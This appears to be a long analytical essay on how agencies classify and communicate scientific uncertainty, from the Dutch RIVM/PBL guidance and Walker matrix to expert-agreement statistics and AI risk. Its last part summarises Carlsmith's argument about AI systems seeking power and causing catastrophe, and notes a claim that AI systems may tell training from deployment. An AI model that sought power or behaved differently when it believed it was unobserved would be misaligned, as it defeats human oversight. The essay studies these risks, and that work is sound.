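Hans de Kwaadsteniet's accusation against his employer, the Dutch public health institute RIVM, led the institute to make an uncertainty typology, the Walker matrix, part of its office procedure. Staff in its environmental branch, which later became the agency PBL, had to use the matrix within project deadlines and budgets while a ministry waited for an answer.

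### The 1999 crisis

De Kwaadsteniet was a senior statistician who had tried for years to convince his superiors that they relied too much on simulation and too little on measurement. On 20 January 1999 he made the case in the newspaper *Trouw*, which ran the front-page headline "Environmental Institute Lies and Deceives". According to Petersen (2006), in *Simulation Uncertainty and the Challenge of Postnormal Science*, his actual complaint was that the institute's yearly environmental report suggested too much accuracy. The report included many model results that nobody had compared rigorously with observations, mostly because there weren't enough detailed data.

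RIVM suspended de Kwaadsteniet. It replied that it spent a significant share of its research budget on observations and had not deliberately left out uncertainties. It also promised to publish more about them. Its environment director, Klaas van Egmond, said that without models nobody could work out which source had caused which pollution. Both men could have been right, because a model can be indispensable and still poorly tested.

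The affair reached Parliament within days. Jan Pronk, the environment minister, defended the institute's integrity and gave it extra money for monitoring. In return, it agreed to more regular outside reviews and better communication of uncertainty. Pronk reported on progress in an April letter, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Volkshuisvesting, Ruimtelijke Ordening en Milieubeheer* (1999). The institute's supervisory committee would report on how to arrange independent checks of its figures and regular tests of its models. RIVM would appoint a confidential adviser, an idea that had come up when MPs discussed whistle-blowers. Pronk would also press it to print reliability margins beside its figures.

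None of this required a typology. But a minister can't tell from a margin of error whether the analysts studied the wrong problem. After the outside reviews, the institute decided that its staff needed guidance on the whole process, from framing a problem to reporting the results.

### From a long questionnaire to a checklist

RIVM commissioned the work in 2001 from a team led by Jeroen van der Sluijs of Utrecht University. Janssen, Petersen and colleagues, in *Towards Guidance in Assessing and Communicating Uncertainties*, describe what happened when the team showed employees its draft, a detailed questionnaire, that November. Many found it very thorough but too comprehensive to apply easily in every case. They wanted something short and practical, with specific suggestions, so the team spent 2002 writing shorter versions. The finished guidance had five parts:

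| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Mini-checklist | One statement of good practice on each of six topics |
| Quickscan questionnaire | More detailed questions on the same topics |
| Hints and actions list | Advice that depends on the answers to the quickscan |
| Detailed guidance | The long questionnaire, with a glossary |
| Tool catalogue | Methods such as Monte Carlo analysis and NUSAP, with their strengths, costs and pitfalls |

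How much of this a team should use depends on its resources and on how important the uncertainty is. The second edition of *Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication* (Petersen, Janssen and colleagues, 2013) recommends only the mini-checklist for a team with few resources and a minor uncertainty, and everything up to the detailed guidance for a team with plenty of resources and a major uncertainty.

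### What a project leader does

The six topics are problem framing, stakeholders, indicators, the knowledge base, uncertainties and reporting. For each, the project leader marks how far the study follows the checklist's statement ("mostly", "partly" or "hardly") and writes down why the topic does or doesn't need more work. If it does, the leader turns to the matching question in the quickscan. A leader could mark "hardly" and give a weak reason for doing no more work, but a reviewer could challenge that reason because it is written down.

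Suppose the ministry asks whether a fertiliser limit would bring the invented lake below the legal maximum of 35 micrograms of phosphorus per litre. The short model predicts 30, so the fertiliser limit appears to be sufficient.

Under problem framing, the leader writes down how the ministry, the team and others see the problem. Anglers, for example, may care more about fish dying in the river downstream. If the study will leave out the river, the leader discusses that with the ministry at the start, and the final report addresses whether including it would have changed the conclusions.

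The leader then lists the stakeholders, their views and what the study would gain by involving each one. Farmers, for example, might know how much fertiliser they spread. The leader also has to justify the choice of indicator, since swimmers care about algae and phosphorus is only a proxy for algae.

To assess the knowledge base, the leader compares the quality of knowledge the answer requires with the quality of the knowledge available. If nobody has measured how much phosphorus the mud releases, the ministry should hear about it early. The team can then arrange measurements, or make an assumption and state it in the report.

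The next step is to look for warning signs, such as an estimate close to a legal norm. The lake shows this sign, because the version of the model in which the mud releases phosphorus predicts about 37, over the maximum. The leader should therefore find out whether research could reduce the uncertainty. It also helps to imagine that years from now the problem is much worse than expected and to explain what went wrong, because this can reveal what everyone has missed.

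Finally, the leader checks whether the main message still holds given the uncertainties. "The limit will meet the legal norm" is too strong, so the summary, where most people will read the message, should say that the limit will meet the norm if the mud keeps its phosphorus.

Two of the warning signs are disagreements, one about policy goals and the other about what knowledge would solve the problem. Janssen and colleagues recommend a different response to each. When people disagree about goals, the team should involve them, or at least consider their views, when framing the problem and choosing indicators. When people disagree about knowledge, the team should discuss the rival theories, use what stakeholders know and arrange an outside review.

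This comes closer to diagnosing a dispute than the matrix does, because the leader has to write down who disagrees and about what. But the diagnosis still depends on the leader's judgement. Farmers who dislike the fertiliser limit may attack the phosphorus figures, and a leader who takes the objection at face value will tick the box for knowledge and order a review that won't change anyone's mind.

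### The agency's version of the matrix

PBL's *Uncertainty Typology* presents its classification as a pragmatic synthesis for the agency's own tasks, not as the only correct one. It keeps the levels and natures of the 2003 Walker matrix, adds rows for data and expert judgment, and moves inputs and parameters under the heading of models. It also adds two groups of columns. Analysts use one to rate the knowledge base as weak, fair or strong, and the other to rate the value-ladenness of the choices involved as small, medium or large.

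The analyst enters each uncertainty as a code. A letter shows its importance, from A for crucial to C for moderate, and a number identifies it wherever it appears. Four entries for the lake might look like this, with the columns condensed:

| Uncertainty | Location | Level | Nature | Knowledge base | Value-ladenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: whether the mud releases phosphorus | Model structure | Scenario | Lack of knowledge | Weak | Small |
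| A2: whether to include the river downstream | Context | Scenario | Lack of knowledge | Weak | Large |
| B3: error in the measured load | Data | Statistical | Lack of knowledge | Strong | Small |
| B4: whether farmers will switch to dairy, in an economist's opinion | Expert judgment | Scenario | Both | Fair | Medium |

In the 2003 matrix, the mud and the river differ only in location. The value-ladenness column shows a more useful difference, because someone could measure the mud, but whether to include the river depends partly on whose problem the study is meant to solve.

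In the 2003 matrix, a precisely calibrated settling figure appears only as a statistical uncertainty. With the knowledge-base column, the team can also rate the knowledge base as weak to warn readers that the equation behind the figure may be wrong. If three grades are too coarse, the team can do a full pedigree analysis. Walker and colleagues mentioned both features briefly in 2003 but gave neither a column.

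The new columns still don't record whose values are involved. The anglers' analyst and the farmers' analyst could both write "large" beside the river while wanting opposite things. Analysts also have to rate their own choices, and those who share the ministry's framing may not notice that they made a choice. The agency's developers acknowledge a similar problem with the nature columns, where the researcher's choice between lack of knowledge and variability can determine the result of the whole uncertainty assessment.

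### What the agency required and what staff did

There is better evidence that the agency adopted the guidance than that its staff followed it. According to Petersen, after the guidance was released in December 2002, the agency made it part of quality assurance for all projects and used courses to introduce a growing proportion of its advisers to the method. He also observed that colleagues were thinking more carefully about their modelling choices and paying more attention to uncertainty in reports. He may be right, but he gives no figures, and he had helped to direct the work on the guidance.

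Krayer von Krauss, Walker and colleagues (2006), in *Response to "To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined"*, state that assessors at the institute were applying the guidance "on a regular basis". They give no figures either, and three of them, van der Sluijs, Janssen and Marjolein van Asselt, had helped to develop the guidance. "Applying" it could mean anything from spending ten minutes on the mini-checklist to spending a month on the detailed guidance.

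Petersen, Cath and colleagues (2011) cover the longest period, in *Post-Normal Science in Practice at the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency*. They write that the agency "unwittingly" began a transition from technocratic advice to post-normal science, and that its steps included the uncertainty guidance in 2003 and a guide to stakeholder participation in 2007. Their account combines the perspectives of insiders and outsiders. The insiders are well placed to explain why the agency changed direction, but less so to judge how far it got.

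The best-documented application is the *Environmental Balance 2005*, an issue of the agency's yearly report on the state of the environment. But the staff probably took more care over it than over a routine study, because it was a flagship publication in the series that had caused the crisis.

A before-and-after comparison would be more convincing. In 2001, RIVM reported on how its earlier Environmental Outlooks dealt with uncertainty, based on document analysis, workshops and group interviews. Independent researchers could repeat that study on later reports, count how many state their key assumptions or discuss another framing, and check whether the project files contain a completed matrix.

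### What readers wanted

*Uncertainty communication in environmental assessments* (Wardekker, van der Sluijs and colleagues, 2008) studied what readers of the 2005 report wanted to know about uncertainty. After the report came out, the researchers held workshops with seven policymakers and nine policy advisers, and surveyed 29 people from the report's mailing list. They had also held workshops with 13 experts on air pollution and nine students.

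Sixty-five participants chose the attitude to uncertainty closest to their own. About three times as many chose "quantify" as chose "deliberative". "Quantify" is the view that uncertainty is unwelcome but unavoidable and that scientists should put numbers on it, while "deliberative" is the view that uncertainty can open up a more democratic debate. The 65 included the students and the scientists, so the ratio doesn't describe policymakers in particular.

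The agency's new columns could still be useful to participants who preferred numbers, because participants also appreciated information about the types and sources of uncertainty and about qualitative aspects such as pedigree. They were especially interested in what the uncertainty implied for policy. For the lake, "the limit may fail if the mud releases phosphorus" would probably have helped them more than a completed matrix.

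The policymakers wanted only the most relevant messages. The researchers held the workshop close to the ministries in The Hague, paid travel costs and offered a €25 book token, but still struggled to find policymakers who would give up four hours to discuss the subject. Those who came were probably more interested in uncertainty than most, so ordinary readers may want even less detail.

Wardekker and colleagues therefore recommend releasing the information in layers, with the essentials in the summary and the details further in. They also found that a short phrase can convey a rough probability fairly well. When they tested several terms for a 33% to 66% chance, the median interpretation was 40% to 60%.

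Layering has its own risk, because someone must decide what is essential. Suppose the lake report's summary has room for one sentence about uncertainty. A team used to working with numbers may use it to give the margin of error in the phosphorus load, and mention the choice to ignore the river only in an appendix. The matrix would be complete, but a minister who read only the summary would not learn about the choice the anglers object to.

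### What helped and what got in the way

Pressure from Parliament and support from management gave the guidance a budget, a place in quality assurance and a programme of courses. A typology published only in a journal has none of these. The developers also listened to the staff, and without the short versions many project leaders would probably have ignored the guidance.

Time remained a constraint. A checklist takes less time, but the matrix only identifies which uncertainties need work, and somebody still has to do the sensitivity analysis or interview the farmers. Lack of training was another obstacle. Petersen notes that experts typically don't learn in their own disciplines how to handle such uncertainties when advising governments. A hydrologist, for example, may know several ways to calculate an error margin but have no practice in describing a rival framing.

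Making the procedure compulsory can also backfire if people fill in the forms just to finish them. PBL's *Introduction to the Detailed Guidance* warns against using the guidance so rigidly that it misleads people or gives them "a false sense of security".

### The European Food Safety Authority's approach

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, organises its guidance on communicating uncertainty by the form of the conclusion, and lists eight forms. The simplest is a conclusion with no expression of uncertainty, and the most elaborate is a two-dimensional probability distribution, which can show variability and lack of knowledge separately. The others are a description of a source of uncertainty, a verbal statement of its direction or size, a finding that the assessment is inconclusive, a precise probability, an approximate probability, and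 an ordinary probability distribution. Like the Dutch agency, EFSA gives different audiences different amounts of detail. Its list is more helpful to a scientist deciding how to word an answer, because each form can have its own advice, but the Dutch questionnaire is more helpful for finding out whether people agree on the question. For example, an expert could give a precise probability that the lake will meet the phosphorus norm without answering the anglers' question about the river.

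### The guidance after 2013

For the second edition, the agency merged a shortened hints list into the quickscan, so a project leader could see the advice beside each question. This was another change of the kind staff had asked for in 2001. The agency also published a separate guide to communicating uncertainty. For studies that explore a problem through design, it extended the questions about indicators to cover visualisations.

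The guidance was still online in July 2026, but parts of it were out of date. In its *Web application Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication*, PBL had promised to update the tool catalogue continuously as new techniques became available, yet the entry on NUSAP still relied on work from 2000 and 2001. The introduction to the detailed guidance used the agency's current name but still described it as part of RIVM, which it left in 2006. Staff can still use an old checklist, so the method may be in wider use than the state of the website suggests, but neither the website nor the published accounts show how many staff still use it.

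## Whether two analysts classify the same uncertainty alike

A completed matrix is useful to a reviewer only if another competent analyst would have filled it in much the same way. Suppose two analysts classify the doubt about phosphorus in the lake's mud, and one calls it scenario uncertainty while the other calls it recognised ignorance. The ministry may then be told to run the model both ways or to expect surprises, depending on which analyst it asked. The extent to which different people classify the same things alike is called inter-analyst reliability.

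Reliable classifications can still be wrong. The scientists who promised Cumbrian farmers a three-week ban might all have put their forecast in the same column of a matrix, and all been wrong. But if classifications are unreliable, two analysts with identical opinions about the lake might produce different matrices, so a difference between matrices can't show that the analysts disagree.

### Agreement beyond chance

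The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two analysts agree. Some of that agreement would occur even if they chose labels at random, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts sort 100 uncertainties into the three levels of the Walker matrix and choose the same level for 70 of them. The first uses "statistical" 50 times, "scenario" 30 times and "ignorance" 20 times. The second uses them 60, 20 and 20 times. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would be expected to match on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 40%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.5. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

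Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. If two analysts each put 90 of 100 uncertainties in the first of two categories, they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so raw agreement of 86% gives a kappa of only about 0.22. The analysts may be competent, but with so few cases in the second category, their agreement is weak evidence that they can tell the two apart.

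Overlapping categories also lower kappa. Suppose 40 of 100 uncertainties fit two categories equally well. The analysts agree on the 60 clear cases, 30 in each category, and effectively choose at random for the rest, which gives them about 20 more matches. Their raw agreement is 80%, chance would give 50%, and kappa is 0.6. Without the overlap, kappa would be 1. The Walker levels can overlap in this way. The economist gave a 30% chance that the farmers switch to dairy, which some analysts would accept as a probability and others wouldn't.

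The full Walker matrix requires analysts to classify each uncertainty by location, level and nature. If two analysts agree 80% of the time on each of these, and their disagreements on one are unrelated to those on the others, they will agree on all three only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### The 2006 exchange

Norton and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that analysts could use the Walker matrix consistently. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues, who were six of the seven researchers behind the matrix, replied in the same issue of the journal.

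The first objection was that the matrix's basic terms were defined too loosely. Some researchers use "uncertainty" to mean a feeling of doubt, while others include the causes of doubt, such as randomness. Norton and his colleagues thought these meanings were so deeply embedded in different disciplines that clearer wording alone wouldn't produce a common understanding. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues replied that they had kept the definitions broad to leave room for each field's shades of meaning. They conceded that this made the matrix difficult to apply consistently, at least in the short term.

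This is a large concession, because the 2003 paper was meant to give analysts a common vocabulary. If a hydrologist and an economist can each keep their own meaning of "ignorance", a reader who finds the word in both their matrices can't tell whether they mean the same thing.

Norton and his colleagues also objected that the level column mixes confidence with ignorance, although a confident person can be wrong. They added that it neglects several established ways of describing uncertainty. For example, a farm inspector may be sure that the lake's phosphorus load is between 900 and 1,100 kilograms without knowing which values are more likely. The limits are numerical, so the uncertainty looks statistical, but without probabilities it looks more like scenario uncertainty. The reply treated the complaint about levels as part of the wider disagreement over definitions and didn't explain where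 to put a confident mistake.

A third objection was that separate boxes hide interactions between uncertainties. In the lake model, an extra 100 kilograms of phosphorus raises the concentration by 5 micrograms per litre if flow and settling together come to 20 million cubic metres. If settling is weaker and the total is only 12.5 million, the same 100 kilograms raises it by 8. The effect of an error in the load therefore depends on the settling figure, but the matrix lists the two in separate rows. Krayer von Krauss and his colleagues agreed that uncertainties can amplify or dampen one another, and said that analysts should study these interactions after identifying the uncertainties.

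They gave a similar answer to the fourth objection, that the matrix didn't tell analysts which method to use for each kind of uncertainty. They distinguished four tasks: identifying and communicating uncertainties, working out how they spread through a calculation, judging the quality of the knowledge, and deciding what the results mean for policy. The matrix was mainly for the first task, and the Dutch agency had since combined it with a checklist and a set of methods. That division is reasonable, but it gives the matrix a more modest purpose than the 2003 paper did, which was to improve how decision makers manage uncertainty. Norton and his colleagues had judged the matrix against that earlier aim.

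The last objection was that the matrix omits uncertainties that matter to decision makers. A council that wants a "healthy lake" must turn this goal into a criterion, such as clear water, and then into something measurable, such as phosphorus. Norton and his colleagues found no place in the matrix for doubt about these steps, or about how methods such as cost-benefit analysis combine people's preferences. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues answered that doubt about turning a goal into data belongs under model structure, because the analyst assumes that the measurable system is equivalent to the one people care about. They didn't address the doubt about combining preferences.

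Their answer about goals is defensible, but it illustrates the reliability problem. One group of specialists thought the uncertainty had no place in the matrix, while another put it under model structure. Another analyst might reasonably put it under context, since the choice of phosphorus partly frames the question.

### Seven experts on a herbicide-tolerant crop

Krayer von Krauss, Casman and Small (2004), in *Elicitation of Expert Judgments of Uncertainty in the Risk Assessment*, applied the ideas behind the matrix to a real case, in which a company had genetically modified canola, a kind of oilseed rape, to survive the weedkiller glufosinate. Seed spilled at harvest might grow into weeds that glufosinate couldn't kill, and the crop might pass its tolerance to wild relatives. American regulators had concluded that neither would harm farming.

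Krayer von Krauss's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in policy relevant sciences* (2006), describes the interviews in more detail. In spring 2003, seven experts, four of whom worked for the Canadian agriculture department, reviewed a diagram of the causes and effects that the regulators had considered. They answered questions based on the matrix instead of filling it in, because the researchers feared that so many new concepts would confuse the experts. They also gave each part of the diagram a level of uncertainty from 0 to 1, on a scale divided into the three Walker levels.

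The experts also said whether the uncertainty they had identified in each part came mainly from variability or from lack of knowledge. Some declined to answer outside their field, so the rows don't all add up to seven:

| Part of the assessment | Mainly variability | Mainly lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Which processes to consider | 3 | 3 |
| Which parameters to consider | 5 | 1 |
| How farmers manage weeds and crops | 6 | 1 |
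| Whether the crop can breed with wild relatives | 2 | 5 |
| How seeds survive and sprout | 4 | 2 |
| How well the weeds and hybrids thrive | 2 | 5 |
| Whether other weed controls work | 3 | 2 |

Agreement on nature can be roughly calculated from these votes. Pairing experts who voted on the same row gives 118 pairs, of which 64 (54%) agree. Since 25 of the 44 votes were for variability and 19 for lack of knowledge, the agreement expected by chance is (25/44)² + (19/44)², or about 51%. The experts therefore agreed barely more often than chance, with a multi-rater kappa below 0.1.

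With only 44 votes, that figure could easily have come out differently. The experts may also have been thinking of different uncertainties. If one was thinking about how seed survival varies from field to field and another about how few fields anyone had studied, they could both have been right. Some of the agreement in the table is also puzzling. Five of the six who voted on which parameters to consider attributed the uncertainty mainly to variability, although an analyst chooses the parameters. They may have meant that different parameters matter in different places, or they may have misunderstood the question.

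The experts' ratings of the level of uncertainty also differed widely for most parts of the diagram. Each expert's own ratings, however, varied relatively little from one part to the next. Some stayed near the statistical end, while most stayed around the middle. Krayer von Krauss suggests that this may reflect each expert's general view of uncertainty, or anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a value such as the first one given. In either case, a rating of 0.5 might depend more on the expert than on the seeds.

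Five of the experts also took a consistency test, in which they divided 100 poker chips among the parts of the diagram according to how much they would pay to eliminate each uncertainty. The researchers had already estimated each uncertainty's influence as the square root of the product of its level and the conclusion's sensitivity to that part. An uncertainty with a level of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.8, for example, has an influence of √0.4, or about 0.63, so it should receive more chips than one with an influence of 0.3.

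The experts generally put more chips on uncertainties that came from lack of knowledge, which makes sense because research can reduce them. Otherwise, their chips didn't match their ratings well. Some may not have understood the questions, but the test was also imperfect, because an expert might sensibly put few chips on an important uncertainty that looked impossible to resolve, or many on their own field because they knew what research it needed.

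### Differences in the pedigree scores

The same seven experts used a pedigree matrix like the one for emission data to score the evidence on seven topics against four criteria. In 17 of the 28 combinations, the lowest and highest scores were at least three points apart on a scale from 0 to 4. For evidence on how well hybrids thrive, one expert's scores added up to a quarter of the maximum, while another gave full marks on every criterion.

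They agreed much more closely on whether farmers could kill the tolerant plants by other means. All the proxy and method scores for that question were 3 or 4. This question was probably easier, because farmers had long experience of killing weeds, while hybrids were rare and hard to obtain for experiments.

Seven people agreed much more when using the pedigree matrix for life-cycle data. They each scored the same ten datasets, each describing a different process, and all gave the same number for most of the scores. Where they differed, their scores were usually adjacent on the scale. Differences that affected a dataset's overall quality or uncertainty rating made up less than 10% of all scores. Scoring took each person less than ten minutes per dataset on average.

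The two results aren't directly comparable, because neither set of scores comes with a kappa. If most of the life-cycle datasets were good, people could have agreed often just by giving good scores. The life-cycle task was also more factual. Anyone with the documentation can usually find out how old a dataset is and which country it came from. The canola experts had to rate the general state of knowledge between 1996 and 1998, not particular studies, and they did so several years later.

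One of the life-cycle matrix's developers ran the test, sorted the differences by cause, and improved the matrix and its instructions. Other typologies would benefit from the same testing and revision. The agreement figures come from the version before those improvements, so the revised matrix would need its own test.

### Clearer instructions and stricter rules

Krayer von Krauss and Janssen (2005), in *Using the W&H integrated uncertainty analysis framework with non-initiated experts*, considered how to use the Walker matrix with experts who hadn't seen it before. Many of its concepts are unfamiliar to such experts and some may be controversial, so using the matrix includes explaining them.

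In a second round of interviews in 2005, five academic researchers assessed what was known about transgene silencing, in which a gene that scientists have inserted into a plant stops working. The interviewers replaced the scale from 0 to 1 with a pedigree matrix that described each score, in the hope of making the answers more consistent. Summarising both studies, Krayer von Krauss still concluded that the experts had not used the concepts consistently. But he thought the interviews had revealed uncertainties deeper than the statistical kind that assessments usually report, so a matrix can be useful for prompting discussion even when experts don't apply it consistently.

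A different remedy is to make analysts answer a fixed series of questions. Thompson and Warmink (2017), in *Natural Hazard Modeling and Uncertainty Analysis*, adapt three decision trees, one for each dimension of the matrix, from earlier work by Warmink and colleagues. The analyst chooses among the three levels, for example, by asking whether anyone can quantify the probability and, if not, whether anyone can define the possible outcomes.

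Each uncertainty must have exactly one location, one level and one nature. If it fits two classes, the analyst has described it too loosely and should split it. The lake's flow, for example, would become two entries, one for year-to-year variation and one for a changing climate. Walker and colleagues had let one input appear in several boxes. The stricter rule makes reliability easier to measure, because the usual form of kappa requires each analyst to choose one category per item.

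Thompson and Warmink acknowledge that the borders between categories still cause difficulty in practice and lead to arguments about classification. Two analysts may answer "Can the probability be quantified?" differently for the economist's 30%. They may also split an uncertainty differently, perhaps dividing the flow by season instead of by cause, and then their lists don't contain the same items to compare.

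Putting an uncertainty in a single class doesn't determine which method to use for it, either. This partly answers Norton and his colleagues' complaint, but it also limits what anyone could offer in response. For a knowledge gap in a model's structure at the scenario level, Thompson and Warmink suggest scenario analysis, but add that sensitivity analysis, Monte Carlo methods or expert judgment might also work.

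Skinner and colleagues developed another typology from published work on environmental risk. *Where do uncertainties reside within environmental risk assessments* (2016) combined answers from interviews with experts who had published relevant assessments to describe the levels, natures and locations of the uncertainties. Taking categories from the literature may make them more familiar to analysts. A reader would still need the individual answers to see how far the experts agreed, because combining answers can't make the experts more consistent.

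There is no well-known inter-rater kappa for the full Walker matrix. The oilseed interviews are the most detailed evidence available, but the matrix was designed for use in carrying out or reviewing an assessment, and the seven experts interviewed weren't using it that way. The interviews show that inconsistent use is a problem, but not how often trained analysts at an agency would disagree.

### Three causes of diverging scores

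When two experts give the same evidence different pedigree scores, they may have different information, read the scale differently, or really disagree about the quality of the evidence. Differences in the scores for how well canola hybrids thrive could reflect all three.

One expert might have remembered a good field trial that another had never read. Several experts said the evidence had improved since the crop's approval, so anyone who forgot to ignore the newer studies would also have given a higher score.

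Others may have read the scale differently. A proxy score of 4 means a direct measure of the desired quantity, but one expert pointed out that specialists don't agree on what a plant's "fitness" is or how to measure it. Two people who know the same trial could score it 4 and 2 because they have different quantities in mind.

Two experts really disagree if they still differ after reading the same trial and understanding the scale alike. Much of the evidence came from small, short trials in greenhouses or fields. One expert may think plants that do badly in a greenhouse will also do badly on a farm, while another thinks farms differ too much from greenhouses for anyone to know. Comparing greenhouse and farm results might help resolve this model disagreement.

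Krayer von Krauss and colleagues admitted that, without precise definitions, it is hard to tell whether experts disagree or just interpret the terms differently. They recommended asking experts to justify their answers, which they thought would help somewhat. For example, "I haven't seen any field trials" suggests that an answer reflects missing information, while "I took fitness to mean the number of seeds" suggests that it reflects how the expert read the scale. But experts don't always know why they chose a number, and a reason they invent afterwards may sound as convincing as the real one.

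In principle, if people hold a discussion before scoring alone, as they did at the Dutch ozone workshop, they no longer differ in their information or in how they read the scale, so any remaining differences in their scores are real disagreements. An organiser could check how well people understand the scale by first having them score an invented study. If their scores differ even though everyone knows exactly what the study did, the group should clarify the scale's wording before scoring the real evidence.

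### What discussion does to independence

People who discuss their scores first may agree more because they understand each other better, or because they are reluctant to contradict a senior colleague. Either could explain why the ozone group's scores were closer together on the assumptions it had discussed.

The difference matters when someone averages the scores. Suppose seven experts score some evidence, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of one point. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the average is 1/√7, or about 0.38. But discussion might leave each person's error the same size and give any two people's errors a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because everyone listened to the same confident speaker. The typical error of the average is then √((1 + 6 × 0.5) / 7), or about 0.76. Meanwhile, the typical spread of scores within the group falls from 1 to about 0.71,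 so the experts appear more reliable even though their average is less reliable.

Discussion may still be worthwhile if it corrects enough mistakes. With that much correlation, discussion would have to halve each expert's error just to make the average as accurate as before. It could if most of the experts had misread the scale, but probably not if they had understood it from the start.

An organiser can learn more by asking experts to score twice. Each expert first scores alone and writes a reason, then hears the others' reasons without names or scores, and scores again. An expert who raises a score after learning about a field trial has probably responded to the evidence, while one who moves to the middle without giving a new reason may just have wanted to agree. The first scores are the right ones for calculating kappa, because the raters are no longer independent once they have heard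 each other's reasons.

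## Classifying uncertainty when no model is agreed

The seven canola experts disagreed about a great deal, but they had all reviewed the same diagram of causes and effects, so each could tell which part a question was about. People arguing about AI risk often have no such diagram in common. That is a problem for the Walker matrix, and one can state it as an argument:

1. A location is a place in a model.
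2. For many AI risks, experts share no model.
3. Two experts can point to the same location only if they share a model.
4. So for many AI risks, two experts can't point to the same location.

### How far the argument holds

The first premise follows the 2003 paper, in which Walker and colleagues define a location as a place "within the whole model complex". Context also depends on a particular model, because even when it concerns things outside the model, the model's boundary determines what counts as outside.

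Whether experts share a model depends on the risk. Researchers have published fairly detailed models of how criminals might use AI to break into computers, but much less on other risks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes AI risk modelling as "still in its infancy". It finds that published scenarios tend to cover a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out part of the path from the source of the danger to the harm. This doesn't prove that experts disagree about the missing parts, because they may have similar models in mind that nobody has written down.

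Two experts with different models can still match locations of uncertainty wherever their models overlap, but somebody first has to find the overlap.

The best defence of the matrix is that a drawing of boxes and lines counts as a model, so anyone who can explain how AI might cause harm has one. In the 2003 paper, even the idea that risk depends on probability and consequence qualifies, and nearly everyone accepts that idea. But that model has only two parts, so a doubt about how developers train AI systems and a doubt about how governments regulate them would both go under "probability". A more detailed model has more useful locations for uncertainty, but fewer people will accept it.

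### Two diagrams of one risk

Suppose an engineer and an economist are both worried that AI systems running companies' computer networks will do serious damage that nobody intended.

The engineer draws four boxes in a row, with an arrow from each to the next: how developers train a system, the goals it acquires, harmful actions, and incidents. Beside the last arrow, the engineer writes 10%, an estimate of the share of harmful actions that people fail to stop.

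The economist draws a loop in which incidents alarm the public, alarm leads to stricter rules, stricter rules lead to more testing, and more testing leads to fewer incidents. An arrow from outside the loop shows that competition between developers reduces testing. The economist starts the loop with a fixed number of incidents per company and doesn't ask what happens inside the AI system.

| Doubt | In the engineer's diagram | In the economist's diagram |
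|---|---|---|
| How training affects a system's goals | Model structure | Parameter: part of the starting number of incidents |
| How well people correct harmful behaviour | Parameter: the 10% | Model structure: the ring itself |
| Whether competition will reduce testing | Outside the system | Input: a driving force |

If both experts doubt that people will correct harmful behaviour, one will classify that doubt as "parameter" and the other as "model structure", so their matrices will differ even though they share the same doubt. They may also both write "parameter" but mean different things by it.

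The two versions of the lake equation caused a milder form of this problem, because anyone could translate between them: the longer equation becomes the shorter one when the mud releases nothing. The engineer's and economist's diagrams can't be translated this way, because each has parts the other lacks. Stating a causal story therefore lets an expert produce a matrix, but doesn't make it comparable with another expert's.

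### Carlsmith's chain of premises

One way round this is to give everyone the same argument and ask which step they doubt. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070. The probability of each is conditional on the earlier ones being true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
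| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would achieve | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
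| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Many doubts can be matched to particular premises in the chain. Someone who expects collections of specialised programs to do the work doubts premise 2. Someone who expects the world to react to early failures doubts premise 4 or 5. Someone who thinks that AI systems in charge would create a good future can accept the first five premises and reject the sixth, which is mainly a disagreement about values.

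Carlsmith also gave a version with three premises and assigned 20% to the last, which covers everything from the deployed systems' behaviour to the catastrophe. Suppose two readers both give that premise 5%, one because they think people would regain control and the other because they think losing control wouldn't be so bad. They would appear to agree, although their disagreement is obvious in the longer version.

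More premises aren't always better, though. Carlsmith notes that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. A reader who never goes above 95% can reach a combined probability of at most 74% (0.95⁶) with six premises and 54% with twelve.

Some doubts have no place in the chain. Carlsmith felt that the whole picture was "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also worried that he mostly discussed the subject with people selected for being concerned about it. He tried to allow for both in his numbers, but a reader can't trace them to any one premise. The chain also leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI. Carlsmith treats the product of the probabilities as a lower bound, because a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. A reader who rejects premise 2 might still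 think the danger considerable, for example because scientists could build such systems out of curiosity.

The wording of the premises is another difficulty. Carlsmith admits that people who disagree about a premise "may not have the same thing in mind". One reader may take "much harder" in premise 3 to mean twice the cost, and another ten years of extra research. Both would point to premise 3 but be answering different questions.

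*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) shows how hard it is to match claims between even closely related arguments. It includes a table that matches Carlsmith's premises to its own claims, with a warning that they are "not identical". One of its claims is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. The closest match in Carlsmith's argument is the understanding of power in premise 1, but a system could have that without knowing whether it was being trained.

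### The MTAIR map

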